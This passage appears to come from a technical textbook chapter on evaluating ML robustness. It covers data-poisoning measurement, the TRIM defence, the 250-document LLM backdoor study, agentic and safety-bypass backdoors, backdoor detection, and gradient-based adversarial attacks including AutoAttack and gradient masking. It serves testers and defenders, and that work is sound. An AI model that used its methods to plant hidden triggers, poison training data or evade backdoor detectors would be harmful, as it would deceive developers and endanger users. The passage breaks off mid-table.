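An availability attack is meant to make the model worse for everyone, and the tester measures its effect by the drop in clean accuracy. If changing 500 labels lowers the hypothetical classifier's clean accuracy from 95.0% to 92.0%, the effect is a drop of three percentage points.

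A targeted attack is aimed at inputs the attacker has chosen in advance, such as one photograph of a wolf that the model should misclassify as a dog. An attack on one photograph either works or fails, so the tester repeats the whole attack for perhaps 100 randomly chosen photographs, with a new poisoned training set each time, and reports the share of attacks that worked. If 26 of the 100 work, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 17% to 35%. Clean accuracy is not a useful measure here, because one misclassified photograph changes it by only 0.01 percentage points.

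For a backdoor attack, the tester adds the trigger to test images and measures the attack success rate, which is the share of those images that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. She also measures accuracy on clean images, since a backdoor that lowers it is easy to notice.

Papers group these attacks differently. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) contrasts availability attacks with integrity attacks, while *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) contrasts backdoor attacks with "triggerless" ones. A 90% success rate can therefore mean that an attack succeeded on 90% of chosen photographs in one paper and on 90% of all images with a trigger in another.

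### The two-level problem

Jagielski and colleagues write all these attacks as one bilevel optimisation problem. Let D be the clean training data, D_p the examples the attacker adds, θ the model's parameters and L the training loss. V is a separate set of clean examples, and W is a score for how well the attacker has done. The attacker wants to

maximise W(V, θ*) over D_p, where θ* minimises L(D ∪ D_p, θ) over θ.

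The learner trains on all the data it receives, including the poisoned examples, and W scores the resulting model. For an availability attack, W is the model's loss on all of V. For a targeted attack, W covers only the chosen inputs, and for a backdoor attack it would cover images that contain the trigger.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network. If each training run took an hour, scoring a million candidates for D_p would take 114 years, and a million is a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Training also stops at one of many good settings rather than at the true minimum of L. A different random seed leads to a different setting, so the same poison can work in one run and fail in the next.

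Researchers settle for a local search, which starts with some poisoned examples, estimates how small changes to them would affect the trained model, and keeps the changes that help the attack. The search ends when no small change helps, which may be far from the worst case. Jagielski and colleagues found that the attack's strength depended on the starting point, the parts of each example the search could change, and the score that guided the search. In one case, their best attack raised the error to 6.83 times what an earlier attack achieved. A tester who had only the earlier attack would have judged the training procedure to be much more resistant, so any measured value of R_poison is a lower bound on the true one.

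### Why tolerating noise is not enough

Adding ten values of 1,000 to 990 values that average zero raises the mean to 10. The median moves only about five places up the sorted list, an increase of 0.013 if the original values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose the ten wrong values are random, each equally likely to be 1,000 or −1,000. They partly cancel, and the mean typically moves by about 3. With 100,000 values, 1% of them wrong in the same way, it typically moves by only 0.3. But an attacker who makes every wrong value positive still moves it by 10. A noise test would correctly show that more data makes the mean safer against random errors, but that result doesn't apply to an attacker. An attacker who controls more than half the values can put even the median wherever he likes.

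Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved a similar limit for learning yes-or-no rules. In their malicious-noise model, the attacker gets to replace each training example with probability η, and can choose both the input and the label. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) sets out their theorem: no learner can guarantee an error of ε if η is at least

ε / (1 + ε).

For an error target of 5%, this is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

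The argument needs two rules that disagree on only one input, which makes up 5% of the distribution. Suppose the attacker controls 476 of the learner's 10,000 examples (4.76%) and uses them all to show that input with the wrong label. About 5% of the 9,524 honest examples, also about 476, show it with the right label. The learner sees the two labels equally often for that input, so it cannot tell which rule is correct, and more examples in the same proportions would not help. Under Angluin and Laird's random errors, by contrast, about 25 times as much data is enough to overcome a noise rate of 40%.

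*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) confirms that no amount of data or computing time can overcome the limit, but gives it as 2ε/(1 + 2ε), or 9.1% for a 5% target error. That figure matches a result in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) for learners that may answer at random. The lower limit applies to learners that must give one fixed answer to each input. A learner that chooses between two answers with equal probability on the disputed input is wrong only half the time there, so it can tolerate more poisoned data for the same error.

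Both limits describe the worst case over possible distributions and rules. A developer whose data is only 1% poisoned can't conclude that her model is safe, because her training program may be much less resistant than the best possible learner.

### Linear regression and TRIM

Jagielski and colleagues found the same gap between noise and poison in experiments with linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs. They used records of house sales, loans and patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, with poisoned points making up 4% to 20% of the training set. Their attacks raised the mean squared error by a factor of up to 155.7. In a case study of the warfarin data, the model's recommended dose changed by an average of 93% for 75% of patients, and by 359% for a tenth of those patients.

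Existing statistical methods for fitting a line to data with errors, such as Huber's loss function and RANSAC, did badly against poisoned data. They target points that lie far from the rest, but an attacker can choose points that look like the clean data and still pull the line in the direction he wants.

The researchers proposed a defence called TRIM. Suppose the training set has N points and the developers believe that n of them are clean. TRIM fits the model to n randomly chosen points and measures how far each of the N points lies from the model's prediction. It keeps the n closest points, refits the model to them, and repeats the selection and fitting until the loss stops changing. A poisoned point can stay in the selected set only if it lies close enough to the fitted line to do little harm.

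TRIM has a guarantee that makes no assumption about how the attacker chose the points. If there are α poisoned points for every clean one, and α is less than 1, the best solution to TRIM's problem satisfies

mean squared error ≤ (1 + α/(1 − α)) × loss of the model trained on clean data

on at least a share 1 − α of the clean points. When α is 0.2, so that a sixth of the training set is poisoned, the factor is 1.25. The algorithm may stop at a worse solution than the best one, which would void the guarantee. In most of the experiments, though, its error was within 1% of the error without poison. In the most extreme comparisons it was lower than RANSAC's by a factor of 75 and lower than Huber's by a factor of 1,295.

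TRIM's weak point is that it relies on the number n, which developers facing a real attack don't know. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) gave TRIM estimates of the poisoned fraction from 0% to 10% and found that its effectiveness depended heavily on the estimate being correct. TRIM leaves some poisoned points in the data if the estimate is too low, and discards clean points that the model needed if it is too high. A fair test should therefore vary the amount of poisoned data while keeping the defence's estimate fixed.

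### Running the test

The tester first defines the threat model, including who can alter the data (for example, a labeller, a supplier or anyone with a website) and whether that person can change inputs, labels or both. A labeller who controls 250 labels and a supplier who controls 250 images can each alter 250 training examples, but only the supplier can change the images themselves.

She then varies the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data separately. For the invented classifier, she could train on subsets of the 50,000 images:

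| Training images | 125 poisoned | 250 poisoned | 500 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 25,000 | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| 50,000 | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1% |

If an attack succeeds equally often with the same number of poisoned images in training sets of different sizes, the number decides success. If it succeeds equally often whenever the poisoned percentage is the same, the share decides it. An experiment with only one size of training set can't show which of these holds. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share at 1% while changing the size of the training set, and found no consistent trend across the attacks they tested. They concluded that a percentage alone does not describe an attacker's budget.

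For each cell of the table, she retrains with several seeds and several targets. She should report the separate results as well as their average, because some backdoors work either almost every time or almost never. If five seeds give success rates of 97%, 96%, 95%, 4% and 3%, the average is 59%, but none of the five models has a rate close to that.

She also trains an unpoisoned control model with the same settings and seeds, and measures clean accuracy and attack success on both models. She needs the control to tell how much of the measured attack success would have occurred without the poisoning.

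Any defence the developers use, such as a filter that removes suspicious images, becomes part of the training procedure A. The tester has to repeat the search for poison with the defence in place, using adaptive attacks. A filter that removes 240 of the 250 images in an old attack may remove very few from an adaptive one. Schwarzschild and colleagues described such attacks as relatively unexplored at the time, so early claims about defences deserve some suspicion. A defence that passes the test may still fail against a better attack, a possibility that only a certificate could rule out.

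### A backdoor in the invented classifier

Suppose the attacker wants the hypothetical classifier to label any picture containing a small yellow square as "dog". He can change the pixels and labels of 250 training images, or 0.5% of the set.

Neither the ordinary test nor the noise test reveals the backdoor. The poisoned model gets 94.9% of the clean test images right, compared with 95.0% for the control, a difference of ten images. Retraining the clean model with another seed could easily produce a larger difference. The drop also matches the loss of about 0.1 points expected from the noise curve with 0.5% wrong labels.

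The tester then adds the yellow square to the 9,000 test images that don't show dogs. The model classifies 8,730 of them as dogs, so the attack success rate is 97.0%. She leaves out the 1,000 dog images because "dog" is the right answer for them. If she included them, an attack with no effect would still appear to succeed about 10% of the time.

The 95% interval is 97.0% plus or minus 0.4 points, but it accounts only for the choice of test images for this one model. Results could vary far more between training runs. She runs the control on the same 9,000 images, and it classifies 90 of them (1%) as dogs, so the poison is responsible for nearly all of the 97%. If the square had been big enough to hide the animals, the control might have failed much more often, and the comparison would have shown that.

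Another test uses a blue square as a near-trigger. If the model also outputs "dog" for this input, the backdoor is less precise than the attacker intended, and customers who photograph objects with stickers on them may discover it by accident.

### Attacks that failed on a common benchmark

Published success rates for poisoning used to be hard to compare. Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated the original experiments for four attacks, then tested them on a standard benchmark. In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 version, the attacker could alter 500 training images (1%), changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, without changing the labels. The researchers trained the networks from scratch with ordinary settings and averaged the results of 100 trials.

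| Attack | Kind | Success in its original setting | Success on the CIFAR-10 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Targeted | 92% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | Targeted | 88% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | Backdoor | 86% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Backdoor | 69% | 2.7% |

The original settings had favoured the attacker. Some used outdated networks, and none of the recreated experiments included data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly flipping and cropping images during training. Adding it cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51% and of convex polytope from 88% to 19%. Feature collision worked only 7% of the time if someone flipped the target photograph after the attacker had prepared the poison. Some attacks were also supposed to keep the altered images looking natural, but made a cat unrecognisable.

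The original papers also included few trials. One used 30 and another 50, always with the same pre-trained models, and both concentrated on particular pairs of classes. Success varied widely when Schwarzschild and colleagues drew the pairs at random.

These results don't show that ordinary training is safe. The newer Witches' Brew attack succeeded 26% of the time on the same CIFAR-10 benchmark. Bullseye Polytope succeeded only 2.3% of the time there but 44% on a benchmark with more classes, although the 44% comes from just 25 trials. The best attack on one benchmark was often not the best on another, so a tester should try several. The attackers in these tests also had much less power than the one in the invented example, who could change labels as well as pixels.

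### The 250-document study

Early studies of poisoning in language models usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so the same share requires more poisoned text. For a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens. If attackers needed that much, large models would be hard to poison.

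*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested this assumption in the largest experiment of its kind up to then. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random positions. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

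The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its answers. Perplexity is low for predictable text and high for random text. They considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and worked at every size with 250 or 500, with final rises of more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. This 22-fold drop in the share did not weaken the attack. Anthropic's charts show that with 250 documents the smallest model ended with the weakest effect, a rise of about 240, while the two largest ended between 400 and 500. Changing the amount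 of clean text didn't protect the smaller models either, as the gibberish started after roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

#### Other behaviours and later training

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. To save compute, they resumed training Pythia, an openly published 6.9-billion-parameter model, from a halfway point. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and again found that success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. When the examples were packed densely into a few training batches, the attack needed more of them. They suggest that the model has to take a certain number of separate learning steps on poisoned data for the attack to work.

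Training on clean text afterwards slowly weakened this backdoor. The speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data, but they did not draw a general rule because they had only three such mixtures.

The researchers also poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on example conversations. This backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, showed the same pattern. Both models behaved normally without the trigger.

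#### What 250 does and doesn't mean

The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from tests of one backdoor, which makes a model write nonsense, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that earlier researchers had found code backdoors and safety bypasses harder to produce. The main experiment measured a rise in perplexity, so its results don't show the share of prompts on which the attack worked.

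The largest gap is that the models with pretraining backdoors never went through all the later training that turns a raw model into a product. An attacker also has to get documents into the training data. Anthropic argues that this was always the main obstacle, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

### Replications and challenges

The main claim, that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, has held up in a different setting. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, intended to make an AI agent secretly call a tool. No run produced a backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and backdoors became common only from about 1,000. Near that threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed and could not be predicted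 from the training loss.

Other backdoors need far fewer poisoned examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested small add-on sets of weights and found that an attack became reliable at 23 examples for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and at 15 for one with 7 billion, though the result for the larger model comes from only three seeds. Because thresholds range from 15 to about 1,000 examples, a developer can't treat 250 as a safe minimum or a typical value. She has to measure the threshold for the behaviour she is worried about.

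The share does matter for overall damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned language models with clean ones that had the same design, amount of text and training schedule. When a share ε of the text was poisoned, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text was roughly

C × ε^a,

where C and a are fitted numbers. Simple smooth models of learning predict a = 2, so that doubling the share would quadruple the damage, but the fitted exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. The two findings are compatible. Clean text constantly teaches the model how to write ordinary sentences, so it competes with poison that spoils them. It hardly ever contains the trigger, which may be why adding more of it does so little to dislodge a backdoor.

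#### After the rest of the training

Hu, Hu and colleagues addressed the gap left by the 250-document study in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They poisoned the pretraining text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained each model to operate a computer's command line as an agent, using clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2025 study, so this isn't an independent replication.

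With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the backdoor survived to the end of training. When the trigger was one that can occur in ordinary requests, the final success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. Clean models never produced the command, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. After pretraining, the largest models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks with poison and 58.3% without.

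These rates count a prompt as a success if the agent runs the command at least once in 32 attempts. If every prompt had the same chance of success on each attempt, 92.7% would correspond to about 8% per attempt. Counting this way makes sense when an attacker gets many attempts, but the resulting rates aren't directly comparable with single-attempt rates.

The backdoor also barely showed in tests right after pretraining, because the model hadn't yet learned the conversation format the tests used. It appeared after fine-tuning on clean data. A developer who tests only the pretrained model could therefore approve a model that becomes dangerous after fine-tuning.

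In a single run with the rare string, 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005% of the text) gave a final success rate of 1.4%. A run with 20 times as much poison gave 0.8%, so chance probably explains much of the difference. This is weak evidence that a few documents can plant a harmful behaviour that survives later training.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite trend with size. It tested poisoned public discussions intended to make models prefer one named thing over another. About 40% of the effect survived instruction tuning in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% survived in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. A mild preference that applies everywhere may be easier to train away than a behaviour that ordinary training examples never trigger. Until someone tests both kinds of poisoning in the same models, it isn't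 safe to say that larger models are generally more or less resistant.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

A company that has only the finished model must search it for signs of a backdoor without knowing what trigger to try. TrojAI, a US government research programme, worked on this problem for several years, starting in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has other models for reference. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input pattern that would set off a backdoor. It takes much more compute but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

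Methods that worked on image classifiers often failed on language models, and Reese and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for language models. They also found "natural" trojans, patterns that make a model fail although nobody planted them. For example, a model that has only seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize a cow. Even after testers find a planted backdoor, nobody can yet remove it and be certain that none of it remains.

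A detector's false-alarm rate may not hold for models trained differently from those used to measure it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a weight-based detector that caught every backdoor in its experiments. Its original false-alarm rate was measured only on models trained in one way, and two clean models later trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above the alarm threshold.

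The opposite mistake is to train the clean and backdoored models differently, which lets the detector succeed by recognising the training settings. *TokenScanner* (2026), which examines add-ons for image generators, avoids this by training 120 clean add-ons for each applicable kind of attack with the same settings as the backdoored ones. A thorough test needs both matched clean models and clean models trained in other ways.

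Most evaluations also use backdoors that are unusually easy to catch. *SpecGuard* (2026) checks whether a smaller model can predict the suspect model's answers, and it classified only 0.0% to 0.3% of inputs with a trigger as normal. The attacks in that test worked almost every time. If a backdoor worked only 1.4% of the time, like the one Hu and colleagues measured, nearly all answers to inputs with a trigger would look normal.

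Finding a phrase that makes a model misbehave doesn't prove that someone planted it. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports a search through the vocabulary of language models with known backdoors, which also found many general-purpose jailbreaks. These were real weaknesses, but in one model the planted trigger ranked only 345th, so a tester who assumed the top result was the backdoor would have been wrong.

Some methods try to recover the trigger from the model itself. One scanner samples freely from the suspect model, which may repeat poisoned data it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor.

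*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests for backdoors by feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts. Across six models, this exposed a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, with two false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models. If the rounds were independent and all models alike, 100 rounds would expose a backdoor about 89% of the time but raise a false alarm on about 16% of clean models.

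## Measuring error on adversarial test inputs

To estimate R_adv(f), a tester searches Φ(x), the set of versions of each test image x that an attacker may submit, for one that the model gets wrong. The measured error depends on how well she searches as well as on the model, and a poor search underestimates a weak model's error.

### Random noise and chosen changes

The simplest way to search for adversarial inputs is to add random noise to each image and see whether the model's answer changes. This finds few of them, and a small linear model shows why. Suppose the model separates 3s from 7s in pictures of 28 × 28 pixels. It multiplies each of the 784 brightness values by a weight of 1 or −1, adds up the results to get a score, and answers "7" if the score is positive. If every pixel randomly gets brighter or darker by ε, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by √784 ×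 ε = 28ε. An attacker who knows the weights can make every change push the score in the same direction, which moves it by 784ε.

Suppose a picture of a 7 has a score of 40, and brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The attacker can change the answer to "3" by changing each pixel by slightly more than 40/784, or 0.051, if we ignore pixels that are already fully black or white. Random changes of 0.1, about twice that size, typically move the score by only 2.8. Their chance of moving it by 40 is below 1 in 10⁴⁴, so a tester could try a billion noisy versions, find no error and wrongly conclude that the picture is safe.

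The ratio between the two shifts is the square root of the number of brightness values, so the attacker's advantage grows with image size. The ratio is 28 here, 55 for the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture and about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. For weights of any size, the equal-sized change per pixel that brings the score to zero is the score's absolute value divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. The example in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) moves each pixel twice that far, which reverses the score's sign.

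Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain why small changes fool models. Their linear model for telling 3s from 7s got 1.6% of ordinary MNIST digits wrong, but 99% when each pixel could change by 0.25. They also found that training on random noise gave little protection against attack. A neural network got 89.4% of attacked digits wrong after normal training, and 86.2% and 90.4% after training with two kinds of noise. Training on attacked digits reduced the error to 17.9%.

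### Choosing the permitted changes

For images, testers usually limit the size of the change with a norm, a formula that turns a list of changes into a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one brightness value, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed. On CIFAR-10, common limits are 8/255 for ℓ∞, or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, and 0.5 for ℓ2.

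These two budgets allow different attacks. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255, the full ℓ∞ budget, produces an ℓ2 change of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An attacker who stays within the ℓ2 budget could change a single value by half the brightness range, about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget.

The budget also has to be small enough that the original label stays correct. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. A classifier gives every grey square the same answer, so with ten classes of equal size its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. Yet an earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.7, so its attack must have been too weak. At smaller budgets, the tester can ask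 people to label a sample of the altered images to check that the original labels are still correct.

Norms work badly for program files because changing one byte can stop a program from running. For a malware detector, Φ(x) might contain every file an attacker could make by adding unused code or data, renaming functions or compressing parts of the program. The tester runs each altered file on an isolated machine and discards it if it is no longer harmful, so that she doesn't count broken files as successful attacks.

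Changes to text must preserve the meaning that determines the label. An attacker might misspell words in a film review or replace them with synonyms. But if the attacker changes "terrible" to "terrific" and the model then classifies the review as positive, the classification is correct. Automatic measures of similarity can miss such cases, so people need to check a sample of the successful attacks.

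### Following the gradient

Once Φ is fixed, the tester wants to solve this problem for each image:

maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in Φ(x).

L is the smooth loss used in training. The gradient of L with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, has one number for each brightness value, and each number's sign shows whether increasing that value would raise or lower the loss. Developers can compute this gradient quickly with the same calculation they use to train a network.

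Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient once:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL).

For a pixel with brightness 120 and a budget of 8 levels, the method sets the brightness to 128 if the gradient is positive and 112 if it is negative. For a two-class linear model, this is the worst permitted change. A neural network's gradient changes as the picture changes, so a single large step may miss errors.

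Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. The tester starts from a random image within the budget and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL at xₜ) ),

where α is the step size. Π stands for projection, which moves any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. With steps of two levels, the pixel might start at 123 and move to 125 and 127. The next step would take it to 129, so the projection puts it back to 128. The tester recalculates the gradient after each step and stops if the model gives a wrong answer. If it never does, she can restart from another random image, because the search may have reached a point where no small step raises the loss.

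Mądry and colleagues used PGD with a budget of 8 levels to attack a CIFAR-10 network. They had made the network more robust through adversarial training, in which developers attack the training images as the model trains and teach it to classify the altered versions correctly.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

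A tester who used only FGSM would have overestimated the robust accuracy by at least ten points. Networks trained on FGSM images with a large budget learned to handle those images but had no resistance to PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues measured their 17.9% error with FGSM, so a stronger attack might have raised it considerably.

Mądry and colleagues checked whether PGD was missing much by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were very similar, and they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture held up fairly well for their own network, since a stronger set of attacks later left the released version with 44.0% accuracy. It fails for models whose gradients are misleading.

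### What AutoAttack adds

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its loss. They combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning.

Two of the attacks use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the budget to explore widely. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best image found so far.

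One of these runs uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss. When a model is almost certain of the correct class, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A developer could cause this by multiplying all the model's raw class scores by 1,000, which wouldn't change a single answer. The other run therefore uses a loss that ignores such scaling. For a correctly classified image, its basic form is

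−(correct class's score − next-highest score) / (correct class's score − third-highest score).

This loss is −0.5 for class scores of 30, 20 and 10, and it stays −0.5 if every score is multiplied by 1,000. AutoAttack uses a variant of the loss to target up to nine wrong classes, one at a time.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes, queries the model up to 5,000 times and keeps the changes that help. Each attack can fail badly by itself, as these four CIFAR-10 models from Croce and Hein's tests show:

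| Model | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, scaled loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| B | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| C | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| D | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

Attacking model A with cross-entropy alone would have made it look highly robust, when it had no robustness. For 48 of 49 models without random components, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of an attack that needs much more computation.

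AutoAttack takes 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further queries on an image that resists every attack, so some researchers shorten it to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out the FAB attack and uses a quarter of the test images, which gives scores about 0.5% higher than the public leaderboard's. This error is small when comparing models 10 points apart, but it could reverse the order of two models with close scores.

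Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, and their own results show why more testing should follow it. Model D's paper claimed 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and further restarts of two of its attacks have since reduced it to 7.4%.

### Attacks without gradients

When a company sells access to a model, a tester may be able to submit images but not see the parameters. She then has to use a query-based or transfer attack. Square Attack needs the score for each class, while a decision-based attack such as RayS needs only the final label. These attacks are also useful when the tester has the parameters but the gradients are misleading.

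In a transfer attack, the tester trains a surrogate model, uses its gradients to create adversarial images, and submits them to the real model. The result depends heavily on the surrogate, so a failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with seven PGD steps. Its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 50.0% when they used its own gradients, to 64.2% when they used those of an independently trained copy, and only to 86.0% when the surrogate had trained on ordinary images instead of attacked ones.

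The transferred images also have to be strong attacks. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined a defence that adds a layer to an existing robust classifier. The defended classifier had 60.9% accuracy on images that AutoAttack had made against the original. But AutoAttack returns the unaltered image when it can't find an error, so most of these images were clean. Accuracy dropped to 52.2% on transferred images that had been altered to raise the loss as far as possible. The classifier had scored 53.9% without the extra layer, so the defence had made it slightly less accurate under attack.

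### Running the test

Suppose the invented classifier's developers used adversarial training, and the threat model lets a white-box attacker change every brightness value by up to 8 levels. The tester first runs PGD with 20 steps, which leaves 62% accuracy. She then adds two more attacks:

| Attack | Accuracy left by this attack alone | Accuracy left by this and the attacks above |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 62% | 62% |
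| Auto-PGD, scaled loss | 54% | 53% |
| Query-based attack | 68% | 51% |

She counts an image as an error if any attack succeeds on it, or if the model gets it wrong without an attack. The query-based attack is the weakest by itself, but it succeeds on 200 images where the others fail. Averaging the three attacks' results would give 61%, which is the expected result for an attacker who picks one method at random and never tries another. Some papers call the per-image worst case "ensemble accuracy". One is *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which reports AutoAttack's result separately.

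The classifier's adversarial error is at least 49% on these images. The attack success rate is 46.3%, because it counts only the 9,500 images the classifier originally got right, and the attacks caused it to misclassify 4,400 of them. The 95% interval for the classifier's 51% accuracy under attack is about plus or minus one point, but a better attack could lower that accuracy by 20 points.

#### Spending more on the search

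The tester next increases the number of steps from 20 to 100 and then 500, and the number of random starts from one to ten, until the accuracy stops falling. Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy on an MNIST network with 40 steps and one start, but 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts.

A result that has stopped changing may still be wrong. Croce and Hein ran a version of PGD for 1,000 steps with each of seven step sizes, and it tended to level off at a lower loss than Auto-PGD reached. The tester should therefore also vary the step size and the loss function, and check whether a different kind of attack succeeds on any of the images the model still classifies correctly.

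#### Accuracy at each budget

She then repeats the test at other budgets and plots the results:

| Budget in brightness levels | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy left | 95% | 87% | 76% | 51% | 13% | 1% | 0% |

The curve shows how accuracy falls if the attacker can make slightly larger changes than the threat model assumed. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against changes of up to 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply just above that. Two models with 51% accuracy at 8 levels could therefore have very different accuracy at 10. An attack such as FAB can produce the whole curve in one run, because it estimates the smallest successful change to each image. The accuracy at any budget is then the share of images that need a larger change.

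#### Fitting the attack to the defence

Suppose the developers now add a step that rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image reaches the model. Tiny changes to the input usually don't affect the rounded image, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD then has no direction to follow, and accuracy under the attack is 94%. In this situation, called gradient masking, errors still exist within the budget but the gradient doesn't help find them.

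An adaptive attack gets around the rounding step with a method from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). The tester rounds the image as normal when she computes the model's answer, but computes the gradient as if rounding left the image unchanged. This gradient is only approximate, but following it over many steps usually finds errors.

If a defence alters each image randomly, one gradient may point in a direction that helps the attacker only for that random choice. The attacker can average the gradients over many random choices, and the tester should score the adversarial image over several runs. Defences that repeat a calculation many times on an image can make the gradient vanish or grow out of control. Athalye and colleagues attack these defences by rewriting the problem in terms of other variables to avoid calculating the gradient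 through the whole series of calculations.

### Signs of a broken test

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack has failed for its own reasons:

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps | The longer search has probably become stuck |
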